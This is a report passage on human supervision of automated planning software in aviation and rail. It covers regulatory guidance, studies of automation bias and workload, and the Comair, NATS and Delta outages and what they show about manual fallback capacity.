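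EASA (2026) presented a paper to Asian and Pacific regulators in September. The paper lists the first proposal and a draft update of the agency's guidance, issued in June, but not the second proposal. It distinguishes between AI that assists a person, AI that acts under human oversight, and AI that acts with little or no real-time intervention. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and a way to take over.

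EASA's treatment of software tools is especially relevant to solvers. A tool may not need formal qualification (evidence that it is reliable enough for the job) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

If one program builds a roster and a separate one recalculates every duty and rest period from the original rules, the second can catch an illegal roster even when the first has a faulty constraint. A manager who approves the roster after looking only at its total cost hasn't checked that it is legal. But the second program would not catch a roster that is legal but exhausting, so an airline that relied on the first program to prevent fatigue would need another check.

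The FAA is at an earlier stage. Its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out how the agency plans to develop methods for assuring AI safety. The roadmap is not a binding regulation and gives no dates for AI milestones, according to Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. The Air Current reported that the document emphasises treating AI as a tool, not a human. This fits the existing dispatch rules, under which a dispatcher can't share legal responsibility with a program.

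*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence. It covers equipment on board aircraft, for which the FAA already has detailed approval procedures. Airline planning software has no equivalent approval for the dispatcher to rely on.

The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) covers only the department's own use of AI. It would presumably apply to the FAA's use of SMART but not to Alaska Airlines' use of Flyways, although both tools suggest routes and come from the same supplier.

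### Accountability or blame

The case for requiring a signature is strongest for releasing a flight. The captain and dispatcher know they will have to answer for it, so they have a reason to check the plan. Their legal authority also protects them from commercial pressure, since a manager who wants the flight to leave can't approve it in the captain's place. If something goes wrong, investigators know whom to question, and the FAA can suspend a certificate. A company can't pass all of this responsibility to a software supplier.

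Critics reply that a signature can assign blame to people who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest to a failure in a larger system absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint from an expert, Walter: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

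Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the person can check. A captain can compare the planned fuel with the forecast and ask for more, and a mechanic can measure the part. Either can refuse a single flight or repair without stopping the airline. But a manager asked to sign a solver's roster for 5,000 pilots can't review every duty, and rejecting the roster might leave the airline with no usable plan for the month. Requiring the manager's signature would identify someone to blame without making the roster safer.

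An operator could instead require a signature from whoever changes an important setting. Before raising the valve threshold from three seconds to four, an engineer would have to record the reason, test the new value on past data and state how many failures it would have missed. A crew planner could run the solver with the old and new penalties and compare the longest duties. Unlike a captain at the gate, these people have days to investigate, and they control the setting they sign for.

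This would not remove the difficulty entirely. Several people may each make a reasonable change and together leave the airline with too little spare time, so somebody would also have to answer for the combined result. Signing off a setting can become as routine as signing a roster. But there would be a record of who changed what and why, which investigators now have to reconstruct after a failure, if they can.

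## How well people supervise automated plans

Having a person approve or veto plans protects passengers only if that person can tell a good plan from a bad one. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes this harder because it takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the parts designers couldn't automate, which are usually rare and difficult.

Bainbridge's examples came from industrial plants and flight decks, but her argument also fits dispatching. If software orders the trains on ordinary days, the dispatcher has to handle the worst days with less practice and a poorer grasp of what is happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone taking over from a failing program doesn't have that time.

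Watching the program is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in checking the program's decisions, which she called "an impossible task". A company installs a program because it considers more factors, faster, than a person can, and then asks a person to confirm that its decisions are right. The person can't repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the answer looks acceptable.

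In her paper, she argues from other people's research and combines several problems that need different evidence. A supervisor can accept bad advice, reject good advice, miss an alert, or gradually lose the skill needed to judge. Experiments on flight planning have tested the first problem most directly.

### Thirty pilots and a poor route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a planning program and four flights that had run into bad weather. Ten pilots used each of the program's three versions, all with the same weather data. In the first version, pilots drew their own route on a map, and the program worked out the fuel, times and altitudes. In the second, they could also ask the program for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. The third version had both functions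 and displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem.

The researchers chose the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the program's automatic suggestion was poor. It suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge, although a western route was better. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it counted the gap between the storms as clear.

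| | Drew their own route | Could ask for a route | Received a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: took the program's route (reasonable) | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Flight 2: took the more efficient northern side | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Flight 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Flight 3: worked out routes on more than one side | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

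On the third flight, four pilots took the poor eastern route when the program suggested it automatically, compared with one when pilots had to draw their own routes. With only 20 pilots, this difference could be due to chance. If the program version had no effect, randomly dividing the pilots into the two groups would produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time.

The statistical evidence is much stronger for the first flight, but every route the pilots chose on that flight was reasonable. The result therefore shows that the program influenced their choice, but it doesn't show that the program did any harm.

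In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) extended the evidence to 27 airline dispatchers, who would use such a tool every day. They concluded that a suggestion shown while someone is still working out the problem affects both how that person assesses the situation and which route they choose. A poor suggestion could strongly push people towards a poor decision.

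### Why checking didn't save them

Automation bias can occur even when people check the software's suggestion. Nine of the ten pilots who received the poor suggestion worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, the most of any group, and four still chose the bad route.

Several pilots drew the western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes on the last third of the flight. They had no third option in mind, so they went back to the eastern route, which the program had suggested. They had ruled out the western route on turbulence alone and had not considered what would happen if the storms beside the eastern route moved. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

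On the first flight, the program's suggestion changed what pilots looked at. Pilots who drew their own route chose it leg by leg, and north of the storm they had to decide whether to turn towards their destination or stay north for longer. They zoomed in to decide, and saw that the earlier turn passed close to the forecast storm. Many then wondered whether the forecast might be wrong and kept further away. Most pilots who let the program find a route viewed it on the national map, where it looked fine, and never examined that turn.

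Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Telling pilots to be more sceptical would not necessarily have made them zoom in. The same problem could affect a captain who gives a second opinion on a dispatcher's finished route, because the captain may see only the overall picture that made the route look acceptable to the dispatcher.

The bad advice also depended on a default setting. The program looked for a route with no turbulence or rain, so it suggested the eastern one. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it suggested the western route. A different default would have given all ten pilots better advice.

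### What people lose without advice

Withholding suggestions would also have led to some poor routes. On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten pilots who drew their own route went south of the storm, into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. On the third flight, one pilot drew a route around the whole storm system that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

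If the program gives a poor suggestion in 50 of every 1,000 decisions and pilots behave as they did on the third flight, automatic suggestions would lead to 20 poor choices instead of five. If the other 950 decisions resemble the second flight, the suggestions would also prevent 380 inefficient routes, saving about 3,000 minutes of flying. By this rough calculation, the advice is worth having if each of the 15 extra poor choices does less harm than about 200 minutes of extra flying.

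A detour or a diversion might cost less than that, but severe damage in a thunderstorm would cost far more. The researchers designed both flights to be difficult, so neither rate is typical. The calculation still suggests that an airline needs to judge a planning tool by the harm on a few bad days as well as by its average saving, which comes from ordinary days.

### Rejecting good advice

Evidence on people rejecting good advice is weaker, partly because it is hard to prove that the advice was good. On the experiment's fourth flight, the program suggested passing north of a thunderstorm near Dallas. By its figures, that route was three minutes shorter than a southern one and used about 2% less fuel, but the storm was drifting northeast. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route, which gave them a larger safety margin. Layton and colleagues didn't treat either choice as an error.

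The same ambiguity affects any count of declined recommendations in a real control room. A dispatcher may turn down a route because the software is wrong, because the dispatcher is wrong, or because the dispatcher's priorities for safety and fuel differ from the software's settings. To separate these cases, someone has to record the reason at the time and compare it with what happened.

People can also leave good advice unused because checking it takes too long. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made operators perform worse because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. DB InfraGO's dispatchers seem to have had a similar problem. However much they trusted a recommendation, they had to find the trains on another screen and telephone a colleague before using it.

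### British signallers and automatic route setting

Automatic route setting in Britain is a better test of daily supervision than a new planning tool, because signallers have worked with it for years. In a simulator experiment published in 2015, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three arrangements: signallers set every route themselves, trains followed paths defined in advance, or software set the routes from the timetable. Signallers reported less workload at each higher level of automation, both in normal running and during disruption. Their performance varied least from person to person when the software set the routes.

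Observations in working control centres show how signallers use the time that automation saves. *A Systems-Theoretic Computational Model of Human Performance in an Advanced Railroad Dispatch* (Nneji and Cummings, 2024) reproduces figures that Sharples and colleagues published in 2010. Setting routes took up 11.6% of signallers' observed activity at workstations without automation, compared with 7.5% where software did much of it. Planning took up 8.3% without automation and 11.1% with it, while miscellaneous activity took up 4.4% without it and 22.4% with it. The automated and conventional workstations were in different centres, and the researchers observed only a few people at each, so some of the difference may reflect local traffic.

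More time for planning is useful because signallers who look ahead can prevent conflicts. The increase in miscellaneous activity is harder to judge, because a signaller with nothing to do may be rested and ready for the next problem, or may have lost track of the trains.

A later survey by Balfe and her colleagues found that signallers' trust depended heavily on how well they understood the system, as well as on its reliability. If the software holds a stopping train at a junction to wait for a late express, a signaller who knows the reason can leave it alone. Even if the software is reliable, a signaller who can't tell whether it is waiting or has failed must either take over, perhaps needlessly, or wait and risk a longer delay.

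### More work for Dutch controllers

Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) found that automatic train operation, in which software drives the train between stations while a driver supervises, increased controllers' workload in a Dutch simulation. Their study for the EU's rail research programme, *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, involved thirteen traffic controllers, who set routes; six network controllers, who reroute and cancel trains; and seven drivers. The participants ran a simulated stretch of line through Schiphol Airport, first with ordinary trains and then with automatic ones.

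In one scenario, several trains ran six to ten minutes late. In the other, a police operation stopped a train at Schiphol and a switch failed elsewhere. After each run, participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

| Scenario | Staff | Ordinary trains | Automatic trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late trains | Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Late trains | Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
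| Disruption | Traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption | Network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase was statistically significant for late trains but not for the disruption. The drivers' ratings hardly changed.

The extra work came from a mismatch between the automatic trains and the controllers' traffic management system. When a Dutch passenger train is late today, a traffic controller changes the time at which its route will be set and leaves the planned timetable alone. Automatic trains follow the planned times, so the network controllers had to change the timetable itself, which they don't normally do. The traffic management system also didn't detect conflicts between trains or propose solutions, so the staff had to find and solve them themselves.

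This explains how the Dutch and British results can both be right. Automatic route setting took a task away from signallers, whereas the Dutch system automated the driver's task and gave the control room more to update. An operator that looked only at the driver's cab would miss the extra work in the control room.

The trial had several weaknesses. The automatic trains always came second, using the same scenarios. Participants said the repetition made these later runs easier, so the order may have hidden part of the increase in workload, but simulator faults and an unfamiliar stretch of line may have added to the increase. Technical problems also prevented the researchers from measuring performance, so the study shows that controllers felt busier but not whether they made worse decisions.

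Participants' average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale over the day. They were using an unfinished system that didn't fit their procedures, so the drop may show that they learned from the experience.

Aoun, Sehic and colleagues (2026) summarise the same human trials more favourably in *Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment*, writing that operators generally recognised the benefits of automatic operation, including its support for traffic management. In the detailed account, controllers saw very limited benefits and found the current integration unacceptable for daily use. Both descriptions can be true if controllers liked the idea but not the version they tried, though a manager who read only the summary could easily underestimate their objections.

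The companion report also describes a technical demonstration in which software adjusted trains' target times to resolve conflicts. The software couldn't resolve one conflict near Schiphol, so it passed it to a controller, who had to move a train to another track. Bainbridge warned about this division of work, in which software solves the routine conflicts and a person gets the ones it can't solve.

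### Busy hours and missed alerts

A person can miss an alert because nothing has happened for hours or because too much is happening at once. The research on watching quiet displays concerns the first problem. Norfolk Southern's analyst faced the second, and was handling critical alarms on three other trains when the Salem alert arrived.

Average workload can hide periods when a dispatcher has too much or too little to do. Nneji and Cummings cite earlier studies suggesting that performance suffers when people are busy more than about 70% of the time or less than 30%. They built a computer model of a dispatching centre in Texas that handles 12 small freight railways and a commuter line. In one simulated morning, the freight dispatcher spent 98% of the first hour talking or listening and 13% of the second. The two-hour average of 56% is within the range the studies suggest is safe, but an alert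 in the first hour would have competed with almost continuous conversation for the dispatcher's attention.

They then used the British observations to predict how automation would affect the commuter desk, and concluded that it could increase the dispatcher's workload, but to a manageable level. This prediction deserves little weight, because much of the extra workload may be free time. The model includes miscellaneous activity, such as going to the toilet or getting some fresh air, in the dispatcher's working time. The British figure for miscellaneous activity was about five times as high with automation, so the researchers lengthened each such task from five minutes to about 25.

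The model is more useful for comparing traffic levels. It reproduced the pattern of conversation on the freight desk over six days reasonably well, and its results suggested that the day shifts would need another dispatcher once the desk handled about 18 railways. But the researchers found little data on dispatchers' mistakes and took the error rates from studies of locomotive crews, so the model can't predict how many alerts a dispatcher would miss.

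### Losing the skill to judge

Skill loss is central to Bainbridge's argument, but none of these transport studies measured it. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show what happens to a dispatcher after five years of accepting a program's plans. Dutch drivers named loss of skill as a risk of automatic operation, but they were describing what they expected.

It is still plausible that people lose the skills they need to supervise a system when they stop doing its work by hand. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and that they learn to control a process by acting and seeing the result. She added that the first people to supervise an automated system often used to do the work by hand, so their skills may make the arrangement look safer than it will be when their successors take over. Nearly three decades later, *The ironies of automation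 still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that systems had become faster and more reliable, but that the problems she identified remained.

An airline or railway could test for skill loss by giving the same simulated disruption to long-serving dispatchers, recent recruits, and staff from a centre with less automation. Differences in age and experience would complicate the comparison, so it would be better to repeat the test on the same people over several years.

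### From the simulator to daily work

The pilots in the flight-planning experiment had about an hour and a half of training on a program they had never used before. With more experience, some would have learned that the program did not account for uncertainty in the forecast. In that respect, the experiment may exaggerate how often people follow bad advice at work.

Other differences suggest that dispatchers might catch fewer errors at work than the pilots did in the experiment. Each pilot had one flight to consider and knew that researchers were watching, while a real dispatcher may have dozens of flights and be interrupted by phone calls. One of the experiment's four flights came with a seriously poor suggestion. If a program at work is wrong only once in several hundred decisions, its users have little reason to expect an error and few chances to practise finding one. Alaska's dispatchers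 distrusted their route-planning software at first but came to accept it, which is sensible if it is usually right but could make them less likely to notice when it is wrong.

The experiment's explanation should therefore apply to daily work better than its percentages do. People examine some information closely and skip the rest, and being shown a finished plan changes which parts they examine. How often this leads to a bad decision depends on the software, the workload and how quickly people learn of their mistakes.

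### Remedies and the evidence for them

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's argument to the usual remedies of training, procedures, better design and more automation. They suggest that any of these can make the original problem worse. An operator therefore needs evidence that a particular remedy works, even if it sounds helpful.

Explanations are the most popular proposal. The researchers gave a simple one to the pilots who received the poor eastern route, telling them that the program had looked for a route with no turbulence and no rain. This was true and made the route sound safe, but it left out that the program had ignored the chance that the forecast was wrong. A warning that the route passed close to a severe storm might have helped more. Layton and colleagues proposed such an alert but didn't test it.

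Showing several options might encourage people to compare routes instead of accepting or rejecting one. Layton and colleagues suggested displaying the best route on each side of a storm, but nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group had already worked out alternatives on more than one side, and four still chose badly. Dispatchers in northern Italy received a ranked list of solutions and often chose the first. Several options may therefore help only if the display also makes people compare the same risks in each. The researchers warned that users might consider only the listed options and miss a better one.

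There is more evidence for asking people to make their own plan first. Pilots without suggestions looked more closely at the storm on the first flight and chose the poor route least often on the third. But they never received a suggestion afterwards, so the experiment didn't test having people plan first and then see the software's suggestion. Having the software wait until the user asks for advice seems to help little, since three of the ten pilots who could ask for a route still took the poor one.

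Outside transport, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported a more direct test in 2021, in which people used AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or request it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but people liked them less. A dispatcher handling 20 delayed flights might find them even more frustrating. An airline could reserve them for decisions where a mistake would be serious and the dispatcher has a few minutes, such as routing a flight past a line of storms.

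Prospective users support displaying what the software will do next. Some Dutch drivers wanted to know when the automatic system would start braking, because they would be responsible if it went wrong. The British survey also linked understanding to trust, but greater trust is an improvement only when the software is reliable. To show that such a display improves supervision, a trial would have to include some faulty plans and count how often people stopped them in time.

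Bainbridge added that if people must check a program's decisions in detail, the program has to make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow. This may mean giving up some efficiency. Train-dispatching software could settle conflicts one at a time in order of urgency so the dispatcher could follow each step, but it would often find a worse plan than a solver that considered all the conflicts together.

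To keep operators from losing their skills, Bainbridge recommended that they take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical, but she offered no trial data. A railway might hesitate to let people decide the order of trains by hand at a busy junction if the software does it better, but the interlocking would keep the trains apart, and choosing a quiet hour would limit the delay. An airline could have dispatchers plan routes for one past storm a week without the program's suggestions, then compare their routes with the program's. To test whether the practice worked, it could start with half its dispatchers and give all of them the same difficult case six months later.

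## Running the service when the software stops

Manual fallback is the procedure, staff and skill that keep the service running without the software. Even a dispatcher who has kept every manual skill can make only a limited number of decisions in an hour, so fallback depends on how many decisions the service needs each hour and how many the staff can make by hand.

### How the backlog grows

If the service needs d decisions an hour and staff can make m, the backlog after an outage of t hours is

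(d − m) × t

When the software returns, it has to handle new work as well as the backlog. If it can deal with c decisions an hour, catching up takes

(d − m) × t / (c − d) hours

Suppose a storm forces an airline to make 100 crew changes an hour, its schedulers can make 20 by hand, and the software is down for five hours. That leaves 400 changes waiting. If the restored software can handle 150 an hour, the airline needs another eight hours to catch up. If it can handle only 110 an hour, the airline needs 40 hours. If it can handle fewer than 100 an hour, the backlog keeps growing even though the software is running, as happened at Southwest in 2022.

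The formula gives an optimistic result because decisions go out of date. Finding a crew for a flight that should have left two hours ago doesn't solve the whole problem, because that crew may now be late for its next flight. Operators can rarely find more trained staff during an outage, so they usually cancel or hold flights to reduce the number of decisions.

### Comair, December 2004

Comair, a regional airline owned by Delta, tracked its 1,800 pilots and 1,000 flight attendants with a program installed in 1986. The program could process only 32,000 changes to crew trips in a month. Mead (2005), in *Review of December 2004 Holiday Air Travel Disruptions*, found that neither Comair nor the supplier knew about this limit. In the first 11 months of 2004, Comair never needed more than 30,000 changes in a month.

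Snow and ice then hit Comair's base in Cincinnati, and schedulers entered about 6,200 changes between 22 and 24 December. The program shut down at about 22:00 on Christmas Eve. Bad weather causes crew changes, so the program was most likely to reach its limit when Comair most needed it.

Comair kept separate records for scheduling crews on paper. During a four-hour power cut the previous January, schedulers had used them to save seven flights. That pace would have covered about 42 flights in 24 hours, or 4% of the 1,100 due on Christmas Day. The schedulers may have been able to save more than seven, but managers also concluded that they could run only a few flights by hand, and cancelled the whole day's schedule. Three flights left over from the previous evening still departed, to get children travelling alone out of Cincinnati.

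The program was working again after about 24 hours. Comair and the supplier had gone back to the records of 21 December and added only the flights that crews had flown since then, which left out the cancelled trips and reduced the month's count to about 25,800.

Over the next three days, Comair still cancelled or delayed about 2,800 of its 3,400 flights, because crews and aircraft were in the wrong places. It returned to a full schedule on 29 December. The storm had disrupted about nine in ten flights before the program failed, so Comair would have had some of these cancellations and delays even if the program had kept working.

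### Britain, 28 August 2023

NATS, which runs air traffic control over the United Kingdom, uses a program to extract the British part of each flight plan and send it to controllers. At 08:32 on a public holiday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an outside panel, explains what went wrong.

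A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol had added waypoints when it converted this plan to a European format. NATS's program found where the flight would enter British airspace and then looked for where it would leave. It rejected the first two possible exit points because they were not in the airline's original plan.

The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan included DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. The program accepted the match and so calculated that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it.

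Because this was impossible, the program disconnected itself from the controllers' system. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018, none of which had this combination of waypoints.

Staff could now enter plans only by hand, at seven terminals. They could process about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a normal busy hour. Each terminal could handle roughly one plan every seven minutes, so 800 an hour would require more than 90 terminals. NATS adds in its own investigation that all seven terminals relied on a single printer, whose output staff had to translate.

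This did not affect controllers immediately, because their system stored the next four hours of flight plans. But the stored plans became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes, speeds and departure times. Staff had to spend much of their time updating the details of flights already in the air, and NATS reduced the number of flights in stages.

| Time | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
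| 08:32 | Main and backup processors stop | No special limit |
| 11:00 | First restrictions begin | 360 |
| 12:30 | Stored plans are about to run out | 60 |
| 13:00 | Engineers are isolating the Los Angeles plan | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 18:03 | Last restrictions end | No special limit |

The repair took almost six hours because each time engineers reconnected the processor, it received the Los Angeles plan again and stopped. The system that forwarded plans removed one from its queue only after the processor acknowledged it. The engineers had paused new messages and believed that nothing was reaching the processor, so they ruled out a single flight plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault.

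The engineer qualified to do a full restart was on call at home and took about an hour and a half to arrive. NATS contacted the supplier more than four hours after the failure. The supplier, which had built both systems and knew how they worked together, found a solution within about half an hour.

### Why stopping was safe, and what it cost

Stopping the program prevented it from passing on wrong routes, which matters because a controller with a wrong route may not foresee that two aircraft will come too close. Restricting traffic limited the number of aircraft without current plans. A controller has to identify each of these aircraft while managing all the others. NATS found no safety incidents that day resulting from the failure.

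NATS argued that the program could not determine whether one plan was wrong or many, so it was safest to stop and call an engineer. The supplier added that a program can't simply discard a plan, because later messages may amend it. The panel accepted that safety came first but thought the system should have set the problem plan aside.

Later tests supported the panel. In June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version of the program would have sent this plan to staff and continued processing the rest. The supplier had largely rewritten the program in 2021, and the new version lacked the check that made this possible. Stopping was a safe response, but probably not the only one. With the old check, staff would have handled one plan by hand instead of hundreds an hour.

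Early figures reported by Aviation Source News suggest that airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day and operated 5,500. The panel estimated that over 700,000 passengers were affected, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. It estimated the total cost at £75–100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million.

### Delta, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at several airlines. American Airlines had largely recovered by that evening and cancelled only 51 of its mainline flights the next day, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for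 CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta returned to normal on 25 July, four days after most other large airlines had nearly recovered (Webster, 2024).

Delta said that 60% of its most important programs, including their backups, depended on Windows, and that it had to physically reset 40,000 servers. The system that matched crews to aircraft was among those that failed, according to the Miami Herald. Restarting it was not enough, because the cancellations had left crews in places the schedule hadn't planned for. Fortune (2024) compared the slow recovery to Southwest's.

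The evidence on Delta's outage is weaker than the evidence on the other two. The US Transportation Department investigated how Delta treated its passengers, not why its crew system failed, so the technical explanation comes mostly from Delta. Delta is also suing CrowdStrike over losses it puts at more than $500 million, which gives it a reason to emphasise the original fault. Published accounts don't include the number of crew changes its schedulers could make by hand.

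The faulty update explains why Delta stopped flying on 19 July, but American and United received it too. Delta's longer recovery must have had other causes, which could include its larger number of affected servers and its crew system.

### Backups that fail together

A backup helps most when it fails for different reasons from the main system. Suppose the main system and its backup each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, they will both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If one failure in ten has a cause that stops both, they will fail together about once in 10,000 days, or 100 times as often.

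NATS's two processors had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, which protected them against a fire or a broken server, but they ran the same software and received the same flight plan. Delta's backups shared an operating system with the programs they were supposed to replace. Comair had no adequate electronic backup for this kind of failure, though a copy of its system with the same limit and records would have stopped too. It was testing a replacement with a full backup as powerful as the main computer, but that backup would still not protect it from a hidden limit in the software.

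An operator could run different software on the backup, but it would have to pay to develop and test both versions. NATS does this for radar and for radio communication with aircraft. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic organisation that did it for flight plans.

A cheaper improvement is to keep the backup from receiving an input that has just stopped the main system. With hindsight, the supplier agreed that the designers should have done this. Staff would then have to check the withheld flight plan, and any later messages about the flight, by hand. To address NATS's concern about a wider fault, the program could still shut down if several plans failed within a few minutes.

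### When the computer is back but the crews are not

After an outage, crew records are out of date, as they were at Southwest. Comair updated its records by adding the flights its crews had actually flown. Even with correct records, a crew in the wrong city may need a seat on another flight and a night's rest before it can work.

The British failure left airlines with the same problem, although their own computers had not failed. At 20:30, two and a half hours after the last restriction ended, NATS expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick instead of the usual 20 or so. Airlines had already cancelled the flights, and at midday nobody could have told them when the repair would be finished. The Denbighshire Free Press reported two more days of cancellations because aircraft and crews were out of position. The panel found that airlines recovered at different speeds, depending largely on whether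 they had spare aircraft and crews.

Earlier warning might have reduced the number of displaced crews. More than two hours passed after the failure before NATS told Eurocontrol that it needed restrictions, and another hour passed before its first conference call with airlines and airports. Several smaller airlines and airports learned of the problem from the news. NATS worried that warning people about every fault would cause needless disruption, which is a reasonable concern if engineers fix most faults quickly. Airlines told the panel they would rather get some unnecessary warnings than a late one.

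### The price of more manual capacity

At the panel's request, NATS estimated that processing 80% of the program's normal volume of flight plans by hand would take about 200 more people, covering every hour of the seven busiest months, and cost £10.75 million a year.

The extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented all the losses from one failure like that of August 2023 every seven to nine years. The program had been in service for just under five years when it failed, but one failure is too little evidence to estimate how often others will happen. The staff might also not prevent all the losses, because at 80% capacity NATS might still have to restrict traffic at busy times. They would be no help if a different one of NATS's roughly 270 systems failed.

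Keeping the staff competent would be harder than hiring them. In normal service, people at the terminals correct only the few plans that the program rejects, so two hundred more would have almost no real work to practise on. They would risk losing their skills, as Bainbridge predicted supervisors would. NATS also expected so much manual entry to produce an unacceptable number of errors. Regular drills could help with skill but would not make the work much faster. Comair's schedulers had used their paper method 11 months before the Christmas shutdown, and it was still far too slow.

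The panel agreed that full manual cover was not justified on grounds of safety or cost, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements. It reached a similar conclusion about keeping a specialist engineer on site at all times at both control centres, which would take 102 more people and cost £11.5–16.9 million a year. It suggested extra cover for busy periods such as the summer instead. NATS calculated that even if the engineer had already been on site, a solution would probably not have come until 11:23, after it had decided to restrict traffic. Calling the supplier sooner would have cost much less than full manual cover or permanent on-site engineers.

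NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million for its delays in 2023, a small fraction of what the failure cost airlines. A company that compared only its own penalty with the cost of 200 staff would have no financial reason to hire them. The panel therefore recommended that the regulator review NATS's financial incentives, to give the company more reason to keep the service running as well as safe.

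### What changed afterwards

As an interim repair, Comair began tracking pilots and flight attendants separately, which gave each group its own limit of 32,000 changes, and checking the running total every day. It expected to move to a new system by mid-2005. The supplier warned the seven other airlines using the same version of the software. Mead thought the repair should prevent another shutdown of this kind, but noted that an equally severe storm could still cripple the airline.

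NATS quickly added a filter to stop the same combination of waypoints from reaching the processor, and installed a permanent correction three weeks after the failure. It also replaced the telephone system that had worked poorly during its calls with airlines. These changes prevent the same error, but they don't by themselves protect the system from flight plans that are unexpected in other ways. The regulator said in 2024 that it would work with NATS to make sure the processor could keep running through other kinds of error.

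The panel made 34 recommendations, including a review of how NATS tests software, earlier warnings to airlines, and regular rehearsals involving the whole industry. It also wanted the regulator to consider the loss of capacity when deciding which new systems to audit. The regulator had not audited changes to the flight-plan program, largely because it expected a failure to have little effect on safety. The failure did have little effect on safety, but the regulator had not examined the risk of mass cancellations.

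The US Transportation Department closed its investigation of Delta in June 2026 without seeking a penalty, Shepardson (2026) reported. The department was satisfied with the refunds and assistance passengers had received, and told Delta to notify customers promptly of their right to seek a refund. In closing the case, it did not require Delta to change its crew system or its backups. Lawsuits between Delta and CrowdStrike were still pending.

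Britain's main remedy is a new system to replace both the flight-plan processor and the older system that supplies controllers' displays. NATS once planned to have it in the 2000s, then by 2015, and in 2024 the planned date was 2030. The panel expected the staff who understand the old systems to have retired by then.
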